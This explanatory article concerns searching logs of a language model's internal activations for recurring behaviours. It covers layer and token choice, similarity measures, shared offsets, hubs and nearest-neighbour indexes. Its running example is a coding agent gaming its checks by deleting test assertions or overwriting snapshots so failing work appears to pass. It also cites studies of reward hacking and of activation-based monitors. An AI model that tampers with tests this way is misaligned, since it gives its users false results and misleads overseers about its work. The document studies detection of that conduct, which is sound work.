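# Finding recurring behaviours in large logs of a model's internal activations

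## What is in an activation log, and what counts as a recurring behaviour?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes a long series of intermediate vectors, called activations. The software that runs the model normally keeps few of them after a session, which is one conversation or one run of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a code editor). An activation log stores activations, or compressed forms of them, from many sessions. A developer could search such a log for recurring patterns, particularly recurring unsafe behaviour. The idea combines two older lines of work: search engines that compare images or documents as vectors, and interpretability research, which studies what the vectors inside a model represent.

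### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token of its input. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token position at a time, adds the result of further processing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling operation:

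activation after layer *n* = activation after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The activation after layer 20 is the embedding plus forty additions, two from each layer. This running total is usually called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. That output stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a recording from the middle of the stack can contain traces of much earlier steps. For this reason, researchers usually record activations from the residual stream. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

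The information in an activation depends on its token's position as well as its layer. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the first token depends on that token alone, while the activation at the last token can depend on the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) starts from this fact in its study of a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Recording every layer of that model would produce 131,072 numbers per token, or about 1.3 billion for a 10,000-token agent session.

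Each entry in a log would hold the vector, the layer and token position it came from, the session it belongs to and the version of the model that computed it. The session and position let a reviewer find the relevant part of the transcript, which they need to interpret the vector. The model version matters because a distance between vectors from different versions may mean nothing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, and two models that behave alike may use quite different coordinates.

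A developer can also leave the vectors out of the log and recompute them later. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, replayed the exact tokens of finished interactions through the same model, and detectors trained on the replay performed almost identically to those trained on the live computation. A developer who keeps the transcripts and the model's weights can thus regenerate most of what an activation log contains, but has to run the model again to do so.

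### Three ways for a behaviour to come back

A coding agent, for example, may be asked to make a failing program pass its tests. It can repair the program, or it can make the task appear solved by editing the test file so that the failing check disappears or expects the wrong answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, calls this test-oracle tampering and includes changes to stored snapshots, assertions and expected outputs. According to the summary in *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass tasks in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks no agent can pass legitimately, and in some cases they do so by modifying the tests.

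Suppose a developer has found one session in which an agent did this, by deleting a single assertion from a Python test of a billing program. The behaviour could return in another session in three ways:

- The same text again: the agent deletes the same line with the same command.
- Nearly the same text: the agent deletes a similar assertion, and only the file name and a number differ.
- The same behaviour in a different task and wording: in a JavaScript project, the agent overwrites a stored snapshot so that the program's faulty output becomes the expected one.

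Text search already finds identical and nearly identical text, so storing activations for either purpose would be a waste. To find identical text, software compares the strings or short codes computed from them. To find nearly identical text, it counts the short word sequences that two passages share, or the edits needed to turn one into the other.

The JavaScript session shares almost no words with the billing session, so an ordinary text search is likely to fail. A common remedy is a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meaning lie close together. But similar meaning usually amounts to similar subject matter. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that ordinary embeddings tended to group answers to school mathematics problems by what the problem was about. A developer using embeddings to look for test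 tampering would get back more billing programs. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for sorting the failures of language models, adds the model's output and a checker's verdict to the text before embedding it, so that the groups reflect how the model failed. This works only where a checker has already detected the failure.

### When activations could add something

A rule about actions can ignore wording, so different wording alone is not a reason to look at activations. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, flagged any edit to either of two test files. It also used a second language model to judge from the problem and the finished solution whether the agent had cheated. On problems with clear specifications, two of the seven judge models tested made no errors when checked against human review, though the data held only 12 real cases of cheating.

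The file check also shows that surface evidence may not reveal why a model did something. In six runs, Google's Gemini deleted the test script after writing a correct solution. The researchers think this was probably because it had learned in training to clean up its own files. The check flags these runs just as it would flag a deletion meant to hide a bug.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that use activations with a simple classifier that uses features of the final files. They collected 173,561 runs of a small coding model, Qwen3-8B, and scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case of cheating above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared only runs on the same programming problem, so a detector could not score well by learning which problems invite cheating. When the agent could edit the tests, the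 file classifier reached 0.991, and the best detector that used only activations from the moment the agent wrote its code reached 0.981. When the tests were read-only and the agent had to cheat in other ways, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, file features reached 0.973 and activations 0.997. Another detector, which ran the model again over the finished files and used the activations from that pass, reached 0.998 with editable tests and 0.999 with read-only ones, but took roughly ten times as much computing time.

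In the plainest form of the running example, activations recorded during the session, the kind a log would hold, were slightly worse for detecting cheating than a check of the files. Activations did better than the file check only when they came from a second pass of the model. Even in the read-only setting, the advantage over text is smaller than it seems, because a copy of Qwen3-8B that read the transcript and answered a question about it scored 0.995. That method took about 36 milliseconds per run, compared with 3 for the detector on activations from the session itself, and it scored only 0.672 where tests were editable. The prompts also told the agent to pass by any means necessary, which probably makes the cheating more blatant than it would be in ordinary use.

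*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a single-author draft, proposes a principle that fits these results. A monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript leaves open. For example, the transcript shows whether the agent changed the test file, but it may not show whether the agent did so to hide a failure or because it thought the test was wrong.

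How much lies in that gap is uncertain. Oldfield and colleagues trained detectors for two behaviours, giving in to a user's hint and obeying an instruction planted in a code submission. Some detectors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model as it processed an altered version of the transcript, such as a paraphrase. The original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, though the gain was larger on cases where paraphrasing the input changed what the model did. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found a large advantage for activations. Its method stops agent runs early when they are likely to fail. On a simulated shopping task with a small model, activations allowed savings of 41.6 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for features of the agent's visible behaviour. However, those features took little computation, and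 a capable model reading the whole transcript would have been a stronger baseline.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark and a few models, signs of cheating often appear in activations before they appear in the final output. This timing matters to a developer who wants to interrupt a session, but much less to one who searches a log afterwards, when the output is already there to read.

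### Searching, matching and discovering

A developer could put an activation log to three uses, and they differ in what the developer must know beforehand.

Searching from a known incident requires one example. The developer takes an activation from the session with the deleted assertion and searches the log for its nearest neighbours, the stored vectors closest to it under a chosen measure of distance. A person then reads down the ranked results until the sessions stop being relevant.

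The developer needs patterns that someone has already identified and described to match new sessions against a library. As each session arrives, software compares it with every pattern. A pattern may be a stored vector or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Training a probe requires labelled cases, both real and harmless, which a developer with a single incident does not have. Searching the logs, starting from that incident, is one way to collect them.

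Discovery starts without an example. Software groups the stored activations and reports the groups that span many sessions, and a person then has to work out what the activations in each group have in common. Most groups will reflect harmless behaviour, because most of what a model does repeatedly is ordinary work. Discovery is the only one of these uses that could find a behaviour nobody had thought to look for. It is also the hardest to score, since nobody knows how many real patterns the log contains.

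Matching has well-established scores. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Among the detectors of Jiang and colleagues that need no extra run of the model, the best combines activations with file features. It had a detection rate of 99 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. About one run in five in their test data involved cheating, and at that frequency these rates give a precision of about 96 per cent. If one session in a thousand involved cheating, the same rates would give a precision of about 9 per cent, or about ten false alarms for every real case. Across the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic has searched, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean close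 to five million false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, because it compares one real case with one harmless case, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still produce too many false alarms to be usable.

### Recurrence is not anomaly

Operators of large computer systems often rely on anomaly detection, which models normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. A search for recurring behaviours instead looks for activity that resembles earlier activity. The difference matters most for faults present from the start. If an agent has tampered with tests in one session out of fifty since its release, those sessions are part of the data that defines normal, and an anomaly detector may not flag the next one.

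*Taxi* (2026) describes faults of this kind in deployed agents. The method groups the steps of many agent runs by their text, without using activations. One group contained nearly identical login failures, caused by a single revoked credential that was disrupting many unrelated runs. In another, agents kept trying to use a tool that wasn't installed, then gave up on that line of work. In a third, agents extended an investigation beyond the target the user had set. No single run looked like a fault, because the agents adapted and often finished the task. The pattern became visible only when someone compared the runs.

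Anomaly detection is better than a search for repeats at finding an event that has happened only once, because the search has nothing to match it with. A clustering method may even discard the event. The algorithm in *ProbeLLM*, for example, finds dense regions and labels isolated points as noise, but an anomaly detector would report those points. A developer who worries about both old and new faults needs both methods. Neither method shows whether a behaviour is harmful. Gemini's tidying of test files recurs, for instance, but is mostly harmless.

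### How much direct work exists

No published account appears to describe a developer that stores activations from production sessions and searches them for repeated behaviour. Developers may do this privately, and published accounts are easy to miss because the literature is young and scattered. One of the closest published works is Geiger's (2025) master's thesis, *A White-Box Approach to Scalable AI-Explainability*, which studied nearest-neighbour search over compressed activations. Schmalzer's related thesis, *A Whitebox Approach*, compares activations from a model in use with activations from its training samples to trace a prediction back to the data behind it. An informal forum post, *How are activations in a transformer clustered together*, proposes choosing an example, finding the activations closest to it and identifying what they share, which is essentially the search from a known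 incident. The evidence is stronger for the component methods of vector search, probes and transcript clustering, which different groups have tested separately and mostly for other purposes.

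## How are two activations compared?

A search from a known incident starts with a vector, and the billing session contains one for every token at every layer. The developer has to choose a layer, one or more tokens, and a measure of closeness. Each choice affects which stored sessions the search returns as neighbours, and a poor choice can make nearly everything in the log look alike.

### Which layer

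The query and the stored vectors should come from the same layer, because the contents of the residual stream and its typical length change from layer to layer.

Activations at early layers mostly reflect the word itself. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared activations of the same word in different sentences in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Two uses of one word were more similar on average than two different words, but uses of the same word became less similar in higher layers, where the surrounding text had more influence. At a low layer, a search from the token "assert" in the billing session would probably return other uses of "assert", which a text search could have found. A search at a middle or late layer is more likely to find the JavaScript session, in which the agent overwrote a snapshot.

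"Massive activations" also complicate comparisons in middle layers. These are values in a few coordinates, at a small number of tokens, that often exceed the usual size by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, and found that in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer adds them and the last two cancel them. Almost any layer a developer might choose therefore contains some.

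Researchers sometimes choose a layer by precedent. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) describe HARP, an agent that searches a database of activations. They worked at or near layer 32 of a Gemma model because a competing method performed well there. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) instead joins the vectors from all layers into one and then compresses the result. A developer who already knows of a few repeats of a behaviour can also test the layers and pick the one where those repeats rank highest among each other's neighbours.

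### Which tokens

A log can keep the activation of every token, the activation of only the last token in each turn, or the average activation over a turn or a whole session. Combining the activations of many tokens into one vector is called pooling.

If the log stores an activation for every token, a match points to an exact place in the transcript, but the log becomes large. Balasubramanian and Feizi obtained about 26 million vectors for a single layer from about 3,900 documents.

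The last token's activation is a natural summary, since it can draw on everything before it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses it to represent whole prompts. However, the model also uses this activation to choose the next token, so two sessions may match only because the same word is about to follow. Recording at a fixed marker, such as the one that opens the model's turn, at least keeps the token constant. Balasubramanian and Feizi did this when they searched for a secret word that researchers had trained a model to hint at.

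An average preserves whatever persists through a text, so it suits a search for the text's main topics, but it can hide a brief unsafe act. Suppose a session has 200 turns, each described by two numbers. The 199 ordinary turns have the activation (1, 0), and the one unsafe turn has (0, 1). The session's average is (0.995, 0.005), which is rotated about 0.3 of a degree from (1, 0), the average for a session with no unsafe turn. Differences in subject matter between ordinary sessions would almost certainly be much larger, so a search over session averages would miss the unsafe turn.

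Comparing turns or tokens separately and keeping the highest score avoids this dilution. Rumbelow scores a text by its best-matching token when testing for a named concept, and so do Balasubramanian and Feizi. But longer sessions have more chances to match by accident. If one ordinary turn in a thousand passes the threshold, and turns are independent, a session of 200 ordinary turns has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match. A reasonable compromise is to average within each turn and keep the highest-scoring turn, though this could still miss a single bad command inside a very long turn.

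### Which measure

The four measures below include most of those a developer would consider. In their formulas, **a** and **b** are activations with *d* coordinates, ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, and **S** is the covariance matrix of the log, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | **a**·**b** = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d | Whether a high score comes from a shared direction or from sheer length |
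| Cosine similarity | **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖) | The length of both vectors |
| Euclidean distance | √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²] | Any offset common to both vectors, and how much each coordinate normally varies |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(**a** − **b**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**a** − **b**)] | Any common offset, and the original scale of each direction |

These measures can disagree. For example, if the query is (3, 4) and the stored vectors are (6, 8) and (4, 3), cosine similarity ranks (6, 8) first, with a score of 1 against 0.96, because it points in the same direction as the query. Euclidean distance ranks (4, 3) first, at 1.4 against 5. The inner product of the query with (6, 8) is 50, but its inner product with itself is only 25. A developer who ranked by inner product could therefore find an exact repeat of the query listed below a longer vector that points the same way.

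*The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, a 2026 study of harmful prompts, argues for comparing activations by angle. It treats direction as representing a concept and length as representing the concept's intensity, so Euclidean distance mixes the two. The link between direction and concept is a common working assumption. The study also reports that activations grow longer with depth, but this doesn't matter when comparing vectors from a single layer. If the developer first rescales every vector to length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same rankings, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine.

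Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the log normally varies little. This can reveal a subtle signal, but it magnifies noise in the same way. It also requires more data. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the covariance matrix **S** has about 16.8 million entries, and the developer needs more than 4,096 activations before it has an inverse. Dividing each difference by that coordinate's standard deviation takes less data and computation, but ignores correlations between coordinates.

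### The shared offset

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, and activations usually lie well away from it. All the activations at a layer share a large common component, roughly equal to their mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) compares this to a distant galaxy, whose objects can all lie in nearly the same direction from the viewer even though they are scattered widely around the galaxy's centre.

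A shared offset can dominate the cosine between two activations. Suppose the activations are **m** + **u** and **m** + **v**, where the shared offset **m** has length 10, the individual parts **u** and **v** have length 1, and all three vectors are perpendicular to each other. The inner product of the two activations is 10 × 10 = 100, and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting **m** from both reduces the cosine to 0, because **u** and **v** are perpendicular.

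If **u** and **v** pointed in opposite directions, the original cosine would still be 99/101, or 0.98, so all the scores fall between 0.98 and 1. This makes them hard to read, but the neighbours stay in the same order when the individual parts have equal length. If the lengths differ, the order can change too. Suppose a third activation is **m** + 5**u**, whose individual part has the same direction as that of the query **m** + **u** but is five times as long. Its cosine with the query is about 0.93, lower than the 0.99 of the unrelated **m** + **v**. After **m** is subtracted, the scores are 1 and 0, so the third activation correctly ranks above the unrelated one.

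In 2019, Ethayarajh found that random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.95 means little where random pairs reach 0.99, so he subtracted the average for random pairs from every score. This makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't change their ranking.

The effect is still present in recent models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 models on sentences in ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The base version of Qwen3-8B reached 0.99, the same value as in the worked example. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average of 0.75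 for random pairs of text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. Even pairs of one text activation and one image activation averaged 0.65.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the offset as the mean of every vocabulary token's average activation. The offset's length grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, a typical token average differs from the offset by about 0.8 times the offset's length. Using the same arithmetic as the worked example, this ratio implies a cosine of about 0.61, close to Ethayarajh's figure. The match is only approximate because individual activations vary more than token averages do.

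### A few coordinates can dominate

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a handful of coordinates can account for much of this similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they calculated how much each one contributed. In two late layers of XLNet, another early model, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

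A large but constant coordinate mostly raises every score, but one that varies widely can decide the ranking, as Timkey and van Schijndel also found. When they dropped the leading coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the old ones, and the closest pairs were largely different. Yet setting the dominating coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2, so cosine similarity depended heavily on coordinates that mattered little to the models' output. Their tests with Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

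Large current models also have such coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, certain fixed coordinates are unusually large for most tokens, whatever the input. Before each block, these models rescale the activation and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The paper also found that the weights for the outlying coordinates were far below average, in one example 0.006 against 1. A comparison of raw activations can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that the model shrinks before using them. These coordinates still affect the model, because their size makes the rescaling shrink the other coordinates. A developer could try applying the same learned weights before comparing activations.

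### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to centre the activations by subtracting their mean. The developer averages a large sample from one layer of one model and subtracts the result from every stored vector and every query. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a sample of two million activations. A few extreme tokens can distort the mean. If a coordinate has a value of 1,000 at one token in every 1,024, its mean moves by about 1, and subtracting that mean shifts the coordinate in every vector in the log. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in models with strong massive activations, the mean is concentrated in the coordinates where those activations occur. Rumbelow limits the influence of very long vectors by rescaling each activation to length 1 before finding the direction of the mean.

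Centring does not always improve an activation's nearest neighbours. Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's five nearest neighbours came from other languages, and centring changed their score by only 0.003 on average. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) predicted differences in survey data from the distances between a model's activations for 169 demographic groups. At layer 17, centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowered the correlation among groups of the same type, such as combinations of age and political party, for all three types tested. Similarly, centring may separate coding from conversation without helping a developer make finer distinctions, such as between an agent that weakens a test and one that corrects it.

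Another repair removes the top principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The developer finds these directions in a sample and subtracts each vector's component along them. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a rule of thumb of one direction per hundred coordinates, or about 41 for a stream with 4,096 coordinates. Balasubramanian and Feizi remove ten, and only from queries. That is enough for an inner product, because directions missing from the query add nothing to the score even if the stored vector still has them.

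Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Holmström and colleagues found that information about language survived in Qwen3 models. At the layers where languages overlapped most, two directions held 98 per cent of the variance. A classifier using only those directions identified the language no better than chance, while one using everything else was 96 to 99 per cent accurate. Signs of test tampering may not survive in the same way, because in an activation log made up mostly of coding sessions, a leading direction might well describe some common coding behaviour.

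Timkey and van Schijndel compared these repairs by how closely the resulting similarities matched human judgements of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still varied too much. The results of removing components depended heavily on how many were removed. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, was the most reliable method. The less compute-intensive form of Mahalanobis distance described above uses the same rescaling, but here the results are compared with cosine similarity. The test covered only small, older models and the meanings of words, so a developer should repeat it with known incidents before relying on the result.

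The remaining repair is to filter out tokens with little content. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method can exclude punctuation, digits, the marker at the start of a text and a short list of words such as "the", "and" and "you", because these tokens cluster tightly and displace better matches. There is strong evidence for excluding opening tokens. Across most layers of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens in the first position, compared with 0.62 elsewhere. The case for excluding function words is weaker, because Ethayarajh found that their activations were among those that changed most with context. Excluding punctuation and digits could also lose information in a log of coding agents, where a bracket or a digit may be part of the edit that matters.

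### Hubs

Even with a sensible measure, some stored vectors, called hubs, may appear in far too many results. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies them by counting how often each point appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other points. Radovanović and colleagues (2009) had already shown that these counts become more uneven as the number of dimensions grows, and traced this to the nature of high-dimensional space.

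The cause is partly geometric. For Euclidean distance, a vector's average squared distance to the whole log equals its squared distance to the mean plus a constant, so vectors near the mean are slightly closer to the others on average. In high dimensions, most distances are nearly equal, so this small difference can be enough to put a vector near the mean on a great many neighbour lists. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, so it can't remove this effect. With an inner product, vectors that point in the direction of the mean have higher average scores, and centring removes this difference by making every vector's average score with the log zero.

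To look for hubs, a developer can run a sample of searches and count how often each stored vector appears in the results. If a log holds one million vectors and 10,000 randomly chosen queries each return ten neighbours, there are 100,000 results, or an average of 0.1 appearances per vector. A vector that appears 50 times is worth inspecting, particularly if the queries came from unrelated sessions.

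A behaviour being common does not by itself raise its vectors' counts, meaning the number of neighbour lists each one appears on. Suppose 5,000 sessions contain the same behaviour and their vectors form a separate group, so each vector's ten nearest neighbours are all in the group. Those lists have 50,000 places shared among 5,000 vectors, so the average count is still ten. A hub appears on far more lists than average, often those of largely unrelated queries. One safeguard is to accept a match only when each vector is on the other's list. Because a hub's own list has only *k* places, it can match at most *k* of the many vectors that list it.

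## How does nearest-neighbour search find repeats among billions of activations?

After choosing a layer, a pooling method and a measure, the developer can compare the query with every stored vector and keep the closest. This exact search never misses a true neighbour, but the work grows in proportion to the size of the log. Comparing one query with a billion activations of 4,096 numbers takes about 4.1 trillion multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do that arithmetic in under a second, but reading the vectors takes much longer. At two bytes per number, each activation occupies 8,192 bytes and the whole log 8.2 terabytes. A drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second takes about 20 minutes to read it all.

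Twenty minutes may be acceptable for a single search from a known incident, and one pass over the log can serve many queries at once. Exact search becomes impractical when people or programs search all day, or when every stored activation is a query. Comparing every pair in a log of a billion activations would take about 2 × 10²¹ multiplications, or nearly eight months at 100 trillion per second. Approximate search needs far less computation but misses some neighbours. Most approximate methods search only part of the log, compress the vectors, or both.

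### Inverted lists

An inverted-list index divides the log into groups before any query arrives. The software first runs k-means clustering on a sample of activations. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. The software then adds every activation in the log to the list for its nearest centre. When a query arrives, it compares the query with the centres, picks the closest few and searches only their lists.

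If an index divides a billion activations among 65,536 lists, each list holds about 15,300 on average. Searching the 64 lists closest to the query covers about 977,000 activations, or 0.1 per cent of the log. Choosing those lists takes another 65,536 comparisons, so the query needs just over a million comparisons instead of a billion.

This method can miss neighbours that lie across a boundary between lists. On a number line with centres at 0 and 10, a query at 4.9 is closer to 0, but a stored value at 5.1 is in the list for 10. Searching only the list for 0 would miss 5.1 and might return 3 instead. Searching both lists would find 5.1.

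### Product quantization

Scanning a million vectors is much faster if they are already in memory, but the full collection takes up 8.2 terabytes, and few machines have that much memory. Product quantization reduces the memory needed by replacing each vector with a short code. *Protriever* (2025), which describes a search system for protein databases, credits the method to a 2011 paper by Jégou and colleagues.

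The software cuts each vector into equal parts and runs k-means separately on each part, which gives every part its own codebook of typical values. For each stored vector, it keeps only the index of the closest codebook entry for each part. Cutting a 4,096-number activation into 64 parts leaves 64 numbers in each. If each codebook has 256 entries, one byte identifies an entry, so the activation takes up 64 bytes instead of 8,192, and the codes for a billion activations fit in 64 gigabytes.

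For example, suppose the stored vector (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.5) has two halves, and their closest codebook entries are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The vector's code stands for (1, 0, −0.5, 0.5). The true squared distance from the query (1, 0, 0, 0.5) is 0.18, while the estimate from the code is 0.25. Errors of this size can change the order of close neighbours.

The estimate is also quick to compute. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates, so it is also a sum over parts:

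squared distance ≈ (distance from query part 1 to code 1)² + … + (distance from query part 64 to code 64)²

The software first computes the squared distance from each part of the query to all 256 entries in that part's codebook and stores these 16,384 values in a table. Comparing the query with a stored vector then takes 64 look-ups and additions instead of 4,096 multiplications.

*NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers* (2024), a paper on a search engine for cyber-risk research, describes how the two methods work together. Each vector's code describes the vector's difference from the centre of its list. These differences are usually smaller than the vectors themselves, so the codes approximate them more closely. The software subtracts the same centre from the query, so it needs a new table for each list. In the example with 64 lists, choosing the lists takes about 268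 million multiplications, building the tables takes 67 million, and scanning takes 62 million look-ups and additions. The total is about one ten-thousandth of the work of an exact search.

### Index recall

Index recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that an approximate search returns. To measure it, the developer runs an exact search for a sample of queries and compares the results. If the index returns nine of the ten true nearest neighbours, its recall for that query is 0.9. Searching more lists can only help the index find the right candidates, but the scan becomes longer in proportion:

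| Lists searched, out of 65,536 | Activations scanned, out of a billion | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 244,000 | 0.02% |
| 64 | 977,000 | 0.1% |
| 256 | 3.9 million | 0.4% |
| 1,024 | 15.6 million | 1.6% |

How much recall each step adds depends on how the activations are distributed, so the developer has to measure it on the log itself.

Searching more lists can't correct errors caused by compression. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (Hezel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to find the 15 nearest neighbours of every vector in a collection of text embeddings. In a trial on about 200,000 vectors, the team reduced each number to a 2-bit code and compared the codes exhaustively, but recall reached only 0.71. The codes in the worked example are much shorter, at an eighth of a bit per number.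 The 0.71 can't be applied directly to that example, though, because product quantization fits its codebooks to the data, while the competition entry used a method that needs no training.

The usual remedy is reranking, in which the software uses the codes to collect more candidates than it needs, then computes their exact distances from the full vectors. In the same trial, Hezel and colleagues collected 50 candidates per vector and raised recall to about 0.85. On the full collection of 6.4 million vectors, they reached the required recall of 0.8 in 297 seconds, using eight virtual processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. A developer who kept only the codes could still rerank by replaying the candidate sessions through the model to regenerate their activations.

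The compression also has to suit the similarity measure. In the competition's other task, which ranked features from a Llama model by inner product, codes that recorded only direction gave a recall of 0.08, because an inner product also depends on length. Hezel and colleagues solved this by adding one coordinate to every vector. They appended √(*M*² − ‖**v**‖²) to each stored vector **v** and zero to the query **q**, where *M* is at least the length of the longest stored vector. The squared distance between the extended vectors is then ‖**q**‖² + *M*² − 2**q**·**v**. The first two terms are the same for every stored vector, so the smallest distance corresponds to the largest inner product. This change alone reduced the time for the whole set of queries from about 100 milliseconds to 33. A developer who uses cosine similarity avoids the problem by rescaling every activation to length 1.

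### Graph indexes

A graph index links each stored vector to a limited number of others, most of them nearby. *Better Nearest Neighbor Graph Indices via (Efficient) LLM-Guided Pruning* (Wu, Xu and Silwal, 2026) describes the search that most such indexes use. The search starts at an entry point and measures the distance from the query to each vector linked to that point. It then moves to the most promising vector found so far, does the same for that vector's links, and continues until it finds nothing closer or reaches its limit on comparisons. A higher limit generally improves recall but slows the search.

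A search that follows only short links could need many steps to cross a large log. Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016), adds sparse upper layers with long links. The search covers most of the distance in those layers, then descends to the bottom layer, which contains every vector. Hezel and colleagues point out that this design suits queries from outside the collection better. A search that starts at a stored vector and explores the bottom layer can easily get stuck, which is a problem for a developer who wants the neighbours of activations already in the log.

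HNSW normally keeps its vectors and links in memory. In *DiskANN* (2019), Subramanya, Devvrit and colleagues moved most of the index to a solid-state drive and searched a billion vectors on one workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. According to *DiskANN Index (Disk-based Approximate Nearest Neighbor)*, from the documentation for the vector database Zvec, this type of index keeps compressed vectors in memory and the full vectors on disk. The compressed vectors guide the search, and the full ones correct the final ranking. Reading from disk makes each query slower than with HNSW.

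*DiskANN*, a summary of the research by the database company Zilliz, reports 5,000 queries per second on a 16-core machine, with the true nearest neighbour ranked first more than 95 per cent of the time. Subramanya and colleagues found that competing methods levelled off at around 50 per cent on the same measure. But their billion vectors were image descriptors of 128 bytes each, and a 4,096-number activation is 64 times larger. A log of a billion activations would therefore take up far more disk space and be slower to read, so these speeds may not carry over.

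High index recall means only that the approximate search returns nearly the same results as an exact search, and those results may be of little use. Wu and colleagues used text embeddings and an ordinary DiskANN graph to search for documents relevant to programming questions from Stack Overflow. The top ten results contained about 14 per cent of the relevant documents. When a language model replaced some of the graph's links with more useful ones, the share rose to 21 per cent. A developer should therefore test the index on known repeats of a behaviour as well as measure its recall.

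*The Faiss library* (2024), which documents a widely used collection of search methods, recommends choosing an index first by available memory, then by factors such as build time. For an activation log, this favours compressed inverted lists or a disk-based graph over HNSW.

### An early precedent: kNN-LM

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) searched billions of a language model's internal vectors to improve its predictions without further training. They ran the model over its training text and stored one 1,024-number vector for every token, together with the word that came next. They called the method kNN-LM, for *k*-nearest-neighbour language model.

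To predict a word, kNN-LM searches for the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one. Each neighbour votes for the word that followed it, and closer neighbours have more weight. The method then combines these votes with the model's own prediction:

final probability = λ × probability from neighbours + (1 − λ) × probability from the model

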